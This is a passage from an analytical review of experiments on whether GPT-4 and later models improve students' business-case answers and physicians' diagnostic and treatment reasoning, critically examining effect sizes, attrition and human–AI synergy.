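A business case exam is often more open than a law exam, where an examiner would usually accept only a limited set of results. Students read about a company in trouble, get a broad question, and have to decide what the problem is. Bergenholtz, Vuculescu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 helps with this kind of exam in *Leveling Up or Leveling Down?* (*Academy of Management Learning & Education*, 2026). They conclude that it raised weak students' scores and lowered strong students' scores, a pattern that earlier research had also suggested for Minnesota law students. Their data support the gain for weak students much better than the loss for strong ones.

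### An open question and 22 minutes

The experiment took place in a laboratory at Aarhus University, Denmark, in October and November 2023. The researchers recruited 146 people, almost all of them students, and analysed the results of 141. Everyone watched a 13-minute video about the Cure Factory, a pharmaceutical company whose scientists have started to leave. The company pays bonuses of up to 20% of salary to scientists who produce enough papers and applications for patents or grants, regardless of the quality of the work. One scientist complains about colleagues who contribute little and take the credit.

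In the baseline task, students had 22 minutes to discuss the benefits and disadvantages of how the company motivates individual scientists. Nobody had a chatbot yet, and the score measured prior ability. Students who scored 5 or less out of 10 counted as weak and the rest as strong.

In the teamwork task, students had another 22 minutes to discuss what the company should consider when motivating teamwork. One group could now use GPT-4, on a page that recorded every prompt. The other could search the internet but not use a chatbot. Both groups had a transcript of the video, but the researchers blocked copying from it, so students who wanted to give GPT-4 information about the case had to describe it themselves.

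Two of the researchers graded all the answers. They looked for the main problems in the case, the right terminology and relevant insights, and they discussed each disagreement until they settled on a score. They don't report whether they knew which answers came from the GPT-4 arm. Before discussion, their scores differed by roughly 0.85 points on average, on a scale that spans nine points, which they report as about 90% agreement. Two graders who assigned scores at random, with the same spread as the real ones, would reach about 75% agreement by this measure.

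### Higher scores for weak students, but not for strong ones

The published regression gives these average scores on the teamwork task:

| Students | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak on the baseline task | 3.8 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| Strong on the baseline task | 5.8 | 5.6 | −0.2 |

Weak students with GPT-4 did almost as well as strong students. For strong students, the 95% interval for the effect of GPT-4 runs from about −1.1 to 0.7 points, so GPT-4 may have lowered their scores a little, raised them a little or had no effect.

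Bergenholtz and colleagues nevertheless report a "substantial decline" among strong students, because they scored lower on the teamwork task than on the baseline task. But strong students without GPT-4 declined too. They had each scored above 5 on the baseline task, or at least 6 if the researchers gave only whole points, and they averaged 5.8 on the teamwork task.

Regression to the mean predicts such a decline among the strong students, because the researchers identified them by a single score. The correlation between the two scores was 0.46, so a student who scored two points above average on the baseline task would be expected to score only about 0.9 points above average on the next. Only a comparison between arms can show whether GPT-4 made the decline worse, and there is no clear sign that it did.

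The average gain is also uncertain. On the baseline task, before anyone had a chatbot, the GPT-4 arm scored 5.6 and the other arm 4.6. On the teamwork task they scored 5.5 and 4.3, so the GPT-4 arm's lead grew by less than 0.2 points.

The researchers estimate the gain at 0.82 points by comparing students with similar baseline scores. This method treats most of the GPT-4 arm's early lead as luck that would have faded anyway. If that arm really had better students, most of the lead would have lasted, and the gain would be closer to 0.2. The arm could easily have had better students, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of 24 people to an arm rather than individual students. With only about six sessions, one unusually good group can noticeably raise an arm's average.

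The same problem affects the 1.6-point gain for weak students. "Weak" means anyone who scored from 1 to 5 points, and the weak students without GPT-4 may have started lower within that range. A few students in the GPT-4 arm also never used it, and in the main analysis the researchers counted them as working without it. The results were nearly the same when the researchers kept everyone in their assigned arm.

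The difference in how much weak and strong students gained from GPT-4 depends on the baseline score used to separate them. It shrinks somewhat if weak means 6 points or fewer, and it is no longer statistically significant with a cut-off of 4 or 7. In a regression that uses the full range of baseline scores, the gain falls by about 0.2 points for each extra baseline point, but the interval includes zero. GPT-4 probably helped weak students more, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

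### Relief for weak students and overload for strong ones

Bergenholtz and colleagues explain the results with cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can keep only a little information in mind at once. *Intrinsic load* is the mental effort the task itself requires. *Extraneous load* is the effort people spend on unnecessary or badly presented material. If the total is too high, people can no longer think properly about the problem.

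On the baseline task, weak students struggled to understand the case, choose what mattered and organise an answer all at once. On the teamwork task, GPT-4 did much of this for them, reducing the intrinsic load. The students didn't know enough to judge its output, so they copied it with small changes. The copied text was usually better than what they could have written in 22 minutes.

Strong students could already understand the case and organise an answer, so GPT-4 saved them little effort. They normally think for a while, collect ideas and write out the best ones. With GPT-4, they also had to read a long, finished answer, compare it with their own ideas and decide what to keep, which added extraneous load. As time ran short, many gave up and copied most of it, and one described the result as "basically, 99% ChatGPT". Both groups therefore handed in similar text and got similar scores.

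This account comes from interviews with 18 students, 7 weak and 11 strong, held within a day of the experiment. The researchers could compare what students told them with the recorded prompts. The interviews are good evidence that some strong students felt overwhelmed and copied text they would rather have written themselves. Several also said the answer didn't feel like their own work.

But the interviews can't establish that overload lowered anyone's score. All 18 interviewees had used GPT-4, so we can't tell from the interviews whether students without it found the teamwork task just as tiring. The researchers interviewed the first volunteers, who may not be typical. They also didn't measure cognitive load during the tasks. Much of the overload explanation concerns a decline that doesn't appear in the comparison between arms.

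A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 often had almost no information about the case. One strong student, whose score fell from 8 to 3, sent a single prompt about motivating teams of scientists in general and never mentioned the company. A sample answer that earned 5 points lists ten things any team should do and ten it should avoid, but it doesn't discuss the Cure Factory's own problems.

An answer that earned 10 points discussed the individual bonuses and the colleagues who take credit for others' work. Strong students who copied a general answer may have lost marks because it was less specific than what they would have written.

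The two explanations lead to different predictions for newer models. The researchers blocked copying of the case text to imitate real exams, whose cases were too long for the chatbots of 2023. They expect overload to persist as models improve, because students will still have to evaluate a lot of text in little time. But current models can read a whole case, so their answers should be more specific, and copying those answers should hurt a strong student less.

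### How open the task is

Bergenholtz and colleagues argue that AI helps most people on well-defined tasks, where a copied answer is often good enough, but that open tasks under time pressure are different. A larger trial by Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, fits the first part of this argument. In it, 1,053 first-year students received a business case about a university's merchandise shop and wrote up to 180 words on how to get more alumni to know about the shop and use it. On a scale from 1 to 5, students without AI or extra training scored about 2.1, and access to GPT-4o added 0.86 points.

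The question was fairly open, since there are many ways to promote a shop, but the grading was much less so. Graders had a detailed rubric for awareness and usage, and answers that differed more from the others tended to score lower. A model that produces competent, conventional advice does well under such a rubric. Whether a task counts as open therefore depends on the grading as well as the question.

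The two trials can't show that openness caused the different results, since they also used different models, students and graders. Open tasks don't always favour weak performers, either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that AI advice helped strong business owners and harmed those already struggling. Bergenholtz and colleagues cite a similar result from Kenya, where stronger entrepreneurs asked narrower questions and got advice they could act on. Those entrepreneurs did not have a 22-minute limit, so time pressure may matter as much as openness.

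### AI as writer or as commentator

Some of the strong students in Aarhus had wanted to develop their own ideas but started from a finished AI answer instead. Jasmijn Bol, an accounting professor at Tulane University, and two colleagues tested how much it matters which comes first. CIMA, a professional body for management accountants, funded the work, according to AICPA & CIMA's *Co-creating with gen AI* (2025). In FM magazine's *Leveraging gen AI to maximise performance*, the researchers describe two experiments with people recruited online.

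In one experiment, participants imagined that two members of their team were arguing over how to improve retention rates. They had to calm the dispute while keeping the discussion open, either alone or with ChatGPT. In the other, participants described a real conflict from their job and wrote an email to resolve it. Half had AI write the first draft and then revised it. The other half wrote the first draft themselves and had AI comment on it. Evaluators who didn't know the conditions rated quality from 1 to 7.

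| Task and condition | Quality | Words | Sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, no AI | 4.13 | 64 | not reported |
| Imagined dispute, ChatGPT | 4.71 | 169 | not reported |
| Real conflict, AI comments on a human draft | 4.61 | 155 | 5.39 |
| Real conflict, AI writes the first draft | 5.13 | 279 | 4.58 |

Emails that started with an AI draft scored about half a point higher, but their writers felt less ownership of the work. Both differences were statistically significant. The AI-first emails were also almost twice as long, and the researchers found that length affected the ratings. The extra words may have made the emails more helpful, or the evaluators may just have been impressed by thoroughness. No recipients rated the emails, and an annoyed colleague might well prefer the shorter one.

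The magazine article omits the number of participants and how much their scores varied, so readers can't calculate a standardized effect size or a confidence interval. It also omits the version of ChatGPT, how long people took and how much of the AI's draft they changed. The researchers didn't have AI write the emails alone, so we can't tell whether people and AI together do better than AI alone. Everyone in the real-conflict experiment had AI, so it can't show whether AI comments are better than no AI. The 4.13 from the imagined dispute can't be used for that comparison because the task was different.

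The researchers recommend letting AI write the first draft for tasks that aren't central to the organisation, such as a one-off email or a routine internal message. For core work, such as strategy or managing people, they recommend that employees write the draft and have AI comment on it. AICPA & CIMA's *Leveraging Generative AI* (2025) presents this advice as a finding, but neither experiment compared core tasks with peripheral ones.

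The advice for core work is also hard to reconcile with the scores. The researchers write that quality is paramount in such work, yet they recommend human-first drafting, which produced lower quality. An email that resolves a conflict between colleagues is arguably part of managing people, and AI-first drafting did better on that task. The researchers argue that ownership makes employees more motivated and helps them learn. That may be true over months, but the experiments measured only the sense of ownership, right after one email.

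### When the order matters

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, ran a more detailed comparison and published the figures missing from the Tulane article. They asked people in the UK to invent new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors, and analysed 486 responses. In the three guided conditions, everyone started with an idea of their own, and GPT-4.1 then rewrote it, suggested improvements or asked questions about it, depending on the condition. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI. Four people with experience in a carmaker's innovation department rated the results.

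Compared with no AI, rewriting raised the quality of the ideas by 0.55 standard deviations and questions raised it by 0.36. With fewer than 100 people per group, the difference between these two gains could be due to chance. Suggestions and the ordinary chatbot made no clear difference. So whether access to a model improved the ideas depended on how people worked with it.

People whose ideas GPT-4.1 rewrote felt less ownership than those who answered its questions, and their ideas were more alike. In a sample of 20 conversations, 90% of them accepted the rewritten text without adding anything. Answering questions took much more mental effort, but the ideas still improved. Extra effort supposedly hurt the result in Aarhus, but this study suggests it doesn't have to, although these participants were developing a short idea rather than writing an exam answer.

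Other studies support the finding about ownership but provide less evidence about quality. In an experiment with 60 people, Sharma and Mehler (2025, *Whodunit?*) found that those who started an email or story themselves felt more strongly that it was theirs. Tärning, Tjøstheim and Wallin (*More polished, not necessarily more learned*) let computer science students in Sweden choose how to write a course report. Classmates thought the AI-drafted reports were better written. Students who wrote their own draft and then revised it with AI compared well on final course grades with those who used no AI, but they may have been better students to begin with.

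An AI draft is a good starting point only if it is better than what the person would have written, or if the person can fix it. In a classroom experiment with an early version of ChatGPT, 49 students at the French business school HEC Paris did worse on case questions when they corrected an AI answer than when they wrote their own, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI May Harm More Than Help B-School Students, Study Shows*. Newer models write better drafts, which strengthens the case for starting from an AI draft when only the quality of the text matters, but not when a student needs to learn how to write the answer.

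## Physicians answering written clinical cases

Medical researchers often test diagnosis with a **clinical vignette**, a written patient case much like an exam question. Physicians read the patient's history, physical examination and first test results, then write down what they think is wrong and what they would do next. In one well-known trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians but barely helped those who could use it. In several later trials, physicians with AI did much better than those without it.

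### A rubric that rewards reasoning

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave physicians six vignettes based on real patients. The cases came from a collection that was used to test diagnostic software in 1994 and had never been released publicly, so GPT-4 could not have memorised the solutions. The researchers avoided very simple cases and extremely rare diseases, and they replaced terms that would have given the answer away. For example, they described *livedo reticularis* as a purple, red, lacy rash.

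For each case, physicians filled in a grid with three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each one. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and listed up to three next steps, such as further tests. The maximum score was 19 points:

- 3 points for plausible diagnoses
- 6 points for findings that support them
- 6 points for findings that speak against them
- 2 points for the final diagnosis
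- 2 points for the next steps

A physician who named the right disease and wrote nothing else would earn only 3 points, while one who reasoned well but chose the wrong disease at the end could still earn 17. The rubric therefore measures much more than whether the final diagnosis is correct. But it also gives points for writing everything down, which takes a busy physician much longer than a language model.

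### Fifty physicians with GPT-4

The trial took place in November and December 2023 with 50 American physicians, 24 of whom were residents, who are still in specialist training. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. They had one hour for six cases and were told to put quality before finishing them all. Blinded physicians graded the answers.

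The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After allowing for differences between cases and physicians, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 did not clearly save time either.

The researchers also had GPT-4 answer the cases alone, three times each. Its median score was 92%, and they estimated its lead over the unaided physicians at 16 points. The interval for this lead is very wide, from 2 to 30 points, because the model gave only 18 answers.

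These results rule out a large average benefit from giving physicians like these access to GPT-4, but not a modest one. GPT-4 may also have helped more with the final diagnosis than the total score suggests. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, although the interval (0.9 to 4.0) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The final diagnosis is worth so few points that improving it would hardly change the total.

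### Decisions about treatment

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial at almost the same time, also with GPT-4. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, asked 92 physicians how they would manage five patients. Such questions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a large lump in a patient's lung, an immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return for follow-up, while repeated scans may be better for someone with a short life expectancy.

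Physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers after seeing new information. For each case, five experts agreed on a rubric that credited any reasonable answer. The rubrics were so comprehensive that a score of 40% was neither a pass nor a fail, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024).

This time GPT-4 improved physicians' scores. Those who used it averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those who didn't. The estimated gain was 6.5 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, about the same as physicians who used it.

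Physicians with GPT-4 spent two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for time reduces the gain only to 5.4 points, but adjusting for answer length reduces it to 3.7. The length adjustment probably removes too much, because if GPT-4 reminds a physician of something important, the answer gets both longer and better, and part of that real improvement is subtracted.

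A more serious problem is that the rubric never deducted points for wrong answers, so a physician could add a doubtful suggestion from GPT-4 without risking a lower score. The researchers therefore also had the answers rated for potential harm. The share rated highly likely to cause harm was 4.2% with GPT-4 and 2.9% without it, while the share rated as having a medium likelihood was 8.5% with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it. These figures do not clearly show that GPT-4 made the advice more dangerous.

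A later model working alone scored a median of 89% on these cases, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians without AI, according to epocrates, a medical information service. The comparison doesn't show how physicians would do with the later model.

### Why GPT-4 helped in one trial but not clearly in the other

The contrast between the two trials may be partly due to chance. The gains were 2 and 6.5 points, and if the two scales are comparable, the 95% interval for the difference between the gains runs from about −3 to 12 points. The trials therefore don't establish that GPT-4 helped more in the treatment trial, even though only one of the two results was statistically significant.

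GPT-4 alone outscored unaided physicians by an estimated 16 points on the diagnostic cases but only 7 on the treatment cases. Physicians given GPT-4 gained about an eighth of that lead in diagnosis and almost all of it in treatment. If this contrast in physicians' gains is real, it can't be because GPT-4 was better at treatment than at diagnosis.

The treatment trial included some diagnostic questions, and GPT-4 raised scores on these by 12.1 points, compared with 6.1 on questions about management. It is therefore also unlikely that physicians simply accept advice about treatment more readily than advice about diagnosis.

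The form of the answers is a better explanation. In the diagnostic trial, the grid had room for three diagnoses, so a physician who already had three had to drop one to accept GPT-4's suggestion. In the treatment trial, physicians wrote free text and could usually add a good suggestion to what they already had, which is much easier than admitting that their own diagnosis was wrong.

Receiving a case in stages may also have helped, because each new question gave physicians another reason to consult GPT-4 before they had made up their minds. In the GPT-4 arms, more physicians in the treatment trial had been using such tools at least monthly (57%, compared with 36% in the diagnostic trial). Physicians in the treatment trial also received basic instruction and live technical help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, lists the task, the available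 information, the scoring and the interaction as possible reasons for the contrast. The two trials differed in all of these at once, so they can't show which mattered.

### AI as a first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tried to help physicians make better use of GPT-4. They used the same six vignettes and the same rubric as the 2023 diagnostic trial, but replaced the ordinary chatbot with one given detailed instructions for working with a physician. Seventy physicians took part in December 2024 and January 2025.

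In one arm, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its diagnoses and suggested next steps before they answered. In the other, they answered first, then pasted in the case with their answers and decided whether to revise them. The system could also produce a table showing where its answers matched the physician's and where they differed, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

| Condition | Average score | Gain over unaided (95% interval) |
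|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | |
| AI as second opinion | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI as first opinion | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

Scores were 3 points higher when the AI went first, but the interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so a smaller advantage for either order remains possible. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (interval 1.1 to 16). These parts matter most to a patient, but this was one of several comparisons in a study the researchers describe as exploratory.

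The trial had no separate unaided arm, so the 75% is the average score of the answers that physicians in the second-opinion arm gave before they saw the AI's. Some of their later gain may therefore come from looking at the case again. They might also have put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise, although 75% is very close to the unaided score in 2023.

Seeing the physician's answers first also changed what the AI wrote. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% where it answered first, even though the researchers had told it to disregard those answers when it analysed the case. A second opinion is less useful if the first has influenced it, so a better system would hide the physician's answers from the model until it had finished its own analysis.

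After the AI gave a second opinion, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

### Trained physicians in Pakistan

The largest gain came from a trial of GPT-4o in Pakistan between December 2024 and May 2025, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues report in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. Physicians had 75 minutes to answer up to six vignettes, and graders scored their answers with a rubric similar to the American one. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted gain was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2).

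All of the physicians had first taken a course on working with AI. The trial's public record, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes at least 10 hours of training in using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating its output. The physicians ultimately received 20 hours, according to LUMS, the university whose researchers led the study.

Both arms took the course, so the trial measures the effect of GPT-4o among trained physicians, but not how much they would have gained from it without training. It therefore can't establish whether the course explains the difference between this result and the American one, although the researchers stress the importance of training. The physicians in this trial also started from much lower scores than the Americans. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, and so almost 40 points higher than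 those who didn't. Physicians who closed only half of that gap would have gained nearly 20 points. To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to give everyone GPT-4o and randomly assign only some of them to the training.

### Kidney disease and advice from GPT-5

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a newer model that OpenAI has since superseded. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France, worked on up to ten difficult cases. Those in the AI arm answered, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had written in advance, and could then revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the physician's top three.

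Participants without AI were correct 37.2% of the time and those with it 57.5%. GPT-5 alone was correct 77.1% of the time. The 20-point difference between the arms is a fairer estimate of what GPT-5 added than the improvement within the AI arm, from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it, which exaggerates the benefit. Before seeing any advice, participants in the AI arm were correct much less often than those in the other arm, perhaps because they were less able or because they tried less hard, knowing that help was coming.

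The measured benefit of AI also depends on what the unaided arm is allowed to use. In the kidney trial, participants without AI had no competing source of information. The unaided arm of *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, had no access to online resources, according to a copy of its registration at Syfrah (2026). GPT-4o improved scores in that trial, but an ordinary web search might have provided some of the same benefit.

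Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, made a more demanding comparison by letting physicians in both arms search the internet. Those in one arm could also use RaDaR, a small model trained on about 154,000 real and artificial cases of rare diseases. RaDaR raised diagnostic accuracy by 21.4 points. AI can therefore produce a large gain even when the physicians without it can look things up, at least for diseases that most physicians have never seen.

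### Cases that physicians did not finish

In the two American trials that compared GPT-4 with usual resources, every physician stayed in the assigned arm, but many didn't finish all their cases within the hour. Participation in the kidney trial was voluntary and unpaid, and participants could stop at any time. The table's figures for that trial are estimated from the published percentages, assuming that everyone could have answered all ten cases.

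| Trial | Completed with AI | Completed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 125 of 150 (83%) | 119 of 150 (79%) |
| Treatment, GPT-4 | 178 of 230 (77%) | 197 of 230 (86%) |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | about 270 of 530 (51%) | about 285 of 440 (65%) |

Some physicians in the diagnostic trial ran out of time before finishing their cases. This is less worrying than people avoiding one arm of a trial, as may have happened in the German law study, because running out of time depends less on how well someone expected to do. The physicians also received the cases in random order, so the unfinished ones varied. Including partly finished cases did not change the estimated gain of 2 points.

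Trimming bounds show how much the missing answers could matter in the other two trials. They drop answers from the arm with the higher completion rate, here the unaided arm in both trials, until the rates match. In the treatment trial, this removes 19 of the 197 unaided answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the gain is about 4 points when the worst 19 are dropped and about 10 when the best 19 are dropped. In the kidney trial, it removes about a fifth of the unaided answers, and the gain would be about 11 points if all the dropped answers were wrong and about 36 if all of them were right. These ranges don't include sampling error, but unequal completion alone could not have produced either gain.

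Everett and colleagues excluded 38 unfinished cases and analysed 254. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first completed 4.0 cases each, compared with 3.4 in the second-opinion arm. This imbalance is another reason for caution about the small difference in results between the two arms. In Pakistan, 58 of 60 physicians finished the study, so dropout can hardly explain the 27.5-point gain. The rare-disease trial lost 8 of its 84 physicians, which is more concerning but probably not enough to account for its 21-point gain.

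### Why physicians did not reach the model's score

The 2023 diagnostic trial did not test why physicians with GPT-4 scored so far below GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, stresses that the usual explanations, such as poor prompting and physicians dismissing the model's advice, were untested. Later trials provide some evidence for each.

Perhaps many physicians never got a good answer out of GPT-4. They had no training in prompting, and more than a third of those in the GPT-4 arm had used such a tool at most once before. Chat records show that everyone in that arm used GPT-4, apart from three physicians whose records were lost, but some may have asked only one narrow question. Physicians who had used such tools at least monthly gained 5 points and the others gained nothing, but the interval for the experienced group runs from −7 to 16, so this is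 very weak evidence that skill mattered.

The model working alone had a further advantage because the researchers developed its prompt over several rounds and gave GPT-4 the whole case along with the questions. The 92% score therefore depended on careful prompting, and a physician who typed in a few symptoms was in effect using a worse tool.

The results of Everett and colleagues fit this explanation well. The researchers had already written the instructions, so the physicians only had to paste in the case. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored within about 2 points of the AI alone. GPT-4's score was about the same as in 2023, so a better model is unlikely to be the reason. But these physicians also had more experience with AI, and the system added critiques as well as better prompts. The comparison with 2023 involves different people a year apart, so it can't separate these causes.

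In the kidney trial, GPT-5's suggestions were already written and everyone in the AI arm saw them, so bad prompting can't explain the results. In 178 instances, a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Participants corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. This is the most direct evidence that physicians fail to use good advice even when they are shown it. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that recognising a correct suggestion may be a bigger obstacle than the model's accuracy.

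The trial doesn't show why they left those answers wrong. Some may have been confident in their own diagnosis, and others may not have bothered to revise an answer in an unpaid online exercise. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians judging AI in diagnosis were often sceptical because they could not see how the model had reached its conclusion. One evaluator also objected to a model's plan to give a tuberculosis patient high-dose diuretics because it did not account for the patient's severe malnutrition.

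Physicians also can't tell in advance which suggestions are correct. Accepting every suggestion would have raised the average score in the kidney trial, but physicians would also have accepted GPT-5's mistakes. Another Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined that danger by planting errors in the AI's advice. In the trial with the largest gain, physicians outperformed GPT-4o in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that those cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the model seems to have missed.

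## What the studies share: the AI working alone, and who gains most

The table compares the main law, business and medical experiments. Its fifth column shows how the AI working alone scored against people who used it, where both scores are known.

| Task | People | AI and year of trial | Gain with AI | AI alone against people with AI | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German law cases | 33, mostly with legal training | Participants' choice, 2026 | 15.7 of 100 points | Level with four leading models, 3.6 points below the best | 155 answers with AI, 65 without |
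| Minnesota law exams | 48 students | GPT-4, 2023 | Large on multiple choice, none clear on hard essays | AI ahead with the best prompts | Same students both times |
| Minnesota drafting tasks | 59 students | GPT-4, 2023 | −0.07 to 0.24 grade points | – | 22 dropped out and had replacements |
| Six legal tasks | 127 students | o1-preview, Vincent AI, 2024 | 8% to 28% on four tasks | – | – |
| Synthesis of legal sources | About 100 students | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 50% to 70% | – | – |
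| Aarhus business case | 141, almost all students | GPT-4, 2023 | 0.8 of 10 points | – | 141 of 146 analysed |
| Argentine business email | 1,174 adults | GPT-4.1, 2025 | 0.8 to 1.2 standard deviations | – | 64% finished with AI, 66% without |
| Diagnosis, US | 50 physicians | GPT-4, 2023 | 2 points, not clear | AI about 14 points ahead | 83% of cases with AI, 79% without |
| Treatment, US | 92 physicians | GPT-4, 2023 | 6.5 points | About level | 77% of cases with AI, 86% without |
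| Diagnosis, AI as first or second opinion | 70 physicians | Specially instructed GPT-4, 2024–25 | 9.9 points (first), 6.8 (second) | AI 2 points ahead (first), 5 (second) | 254 of 292 cases |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan | 58 physicians | GPT-4o, 2024–25 | 27.5 points | AI 11.5 points ahead | 58 of 60 physicians |
| Kidney disease | 97, mostly specialists | GPT-5, published 2026 | 20 points | AI 20 points ahead | About 51% of cases with AI, 65% without |

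The scales differ too much to rank the gains by size. But most rows show a gain, including those where nearly everyone finished, so skipped and abandoned tasks can't be the main reason AI seems to help. These tasks mostly affect how far to trust the size of a particular gain, especially in the German study.

### Whether the person adds anything to the AI

Seven of the experiments have a score for the AI alone, and people with AI did not clearly beat that score in any of them. The experiments differ a lot in how much of the AI's lead people gained by using it. For example, if unaided people average 60, the AI 80 and people with AI 75, people have gained 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the AI's lead. Synergy would require more than 100%, meaning that people with AI scored higher than the AI alone.

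By this measure, physicians captured about 13% of the AI's lead in the first American diagnosis trial, 51% in the kidney trial and 71% in Pakistan. They captured about 83% when the AI gave its opinion first, and more than 90% in the treatment trial. The German participants captured practically all of the top four models' lead, but only 81% of the best model's lead. These percentages are rough, because each divides one uncertain number by another. Still, a newer model clearly didn't guarantee a higher share. The kidney specialists, who had GPT-5, captured a smaller share than the physicians who had a well-instructed GPT-4.

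The same pattern appears across a much wider range of tasks. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

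The average hides large differences between kinds of tasks:

| Kind of task | Synergy (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Writing a case solution, as in the German study, counts as creating. The positive estimate of synergy for creating tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people and AI did well together on such tasks because people supplied the knowledge or inspiration and AI filled in the routine parts. That advantage may disappear once a model can supply the legal argument too. Whether the person or the AI is stronger matters more than the type of task, and the AI was usually stronger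 in the exam experiments that also scored it working alone.

The search for that meta-analysis ended in June 2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out, so most of its experiments used older kinds of AI that don't write text. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published a synthesis that covers only generative AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, collecting 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone (0.45 to 0.61), but 0.35 below whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (0.18 to 0.52). On an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, they would score about 11 points above people alone and 7 points below the better of the two.

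The gain figure comes from all 451 experiments, but the synergy figure comes from only the 54 that also tested the AI alone. If researchers test the AI alone mainly on tasks where they expect it to do well, the synergy figure overstates the loss on other tasks. Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to 0.20, though the synergy figure stays clearly negative. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few results from the models of 2026.

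Choosing the better of two measured averages also biases synergy slightly downwards. Suppose a person and an AI both have a true average of 70, and researchers measure each with a standard error of 3 points. One will usually come out somewhat high by luck, so the higher measured average will typically be about 71.7. A combination that also truly scores 70 will then seem to lose about 1.7 points. This bias matters when the person and the AI are close and almost vanishes when the AI is far ahead, so it can't explain the loss of 0.54 in the table.

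### When a person can improve on a stronger AI

A person can improve on a stronger AI only if they can at least sometimes tell which of its answers are wrong. This is easiest to see when each question has one right answer and the person can replace any of the AI's answers with their own.

Let *a* be the share of questions that the AI gets right, *h* the share that the person would get right alone, and *r* the share of the AI's answers that the person replaces. If the person picks these at random, the share of right answers changes by

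**change = *r* × (*h* − *a*)**

When the AI is better than the person, *h* − *a* is negative, so random replacement lowers the score. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 60%, replacing a random quarter of the AI's answers with the person's lowers the score by 5 percentage points.

The person therefore has to choose well. Let *f* be the share of the AI's wrong answers that they correct, and *b* the share of its right answers that they spoil. They improve on the AI only if

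**(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *b***

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a person who changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones loses 4.5 points, and must correct 45% of its wrong answers to break even. If the AI is right 98% of the time, a person who makes the same proportion of bad changes loses 4.9 points, and could regain only 2 by correcting every mistake. Better models therefore make synergy harder to achieve, even if the person's judgement stays the same.

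Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They could also have reached 69% by using their own answers in a random 22% of cases and the AI's in the rest. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's could not have raised their score above 81%, so they must have had some idea of when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at making that judgment.

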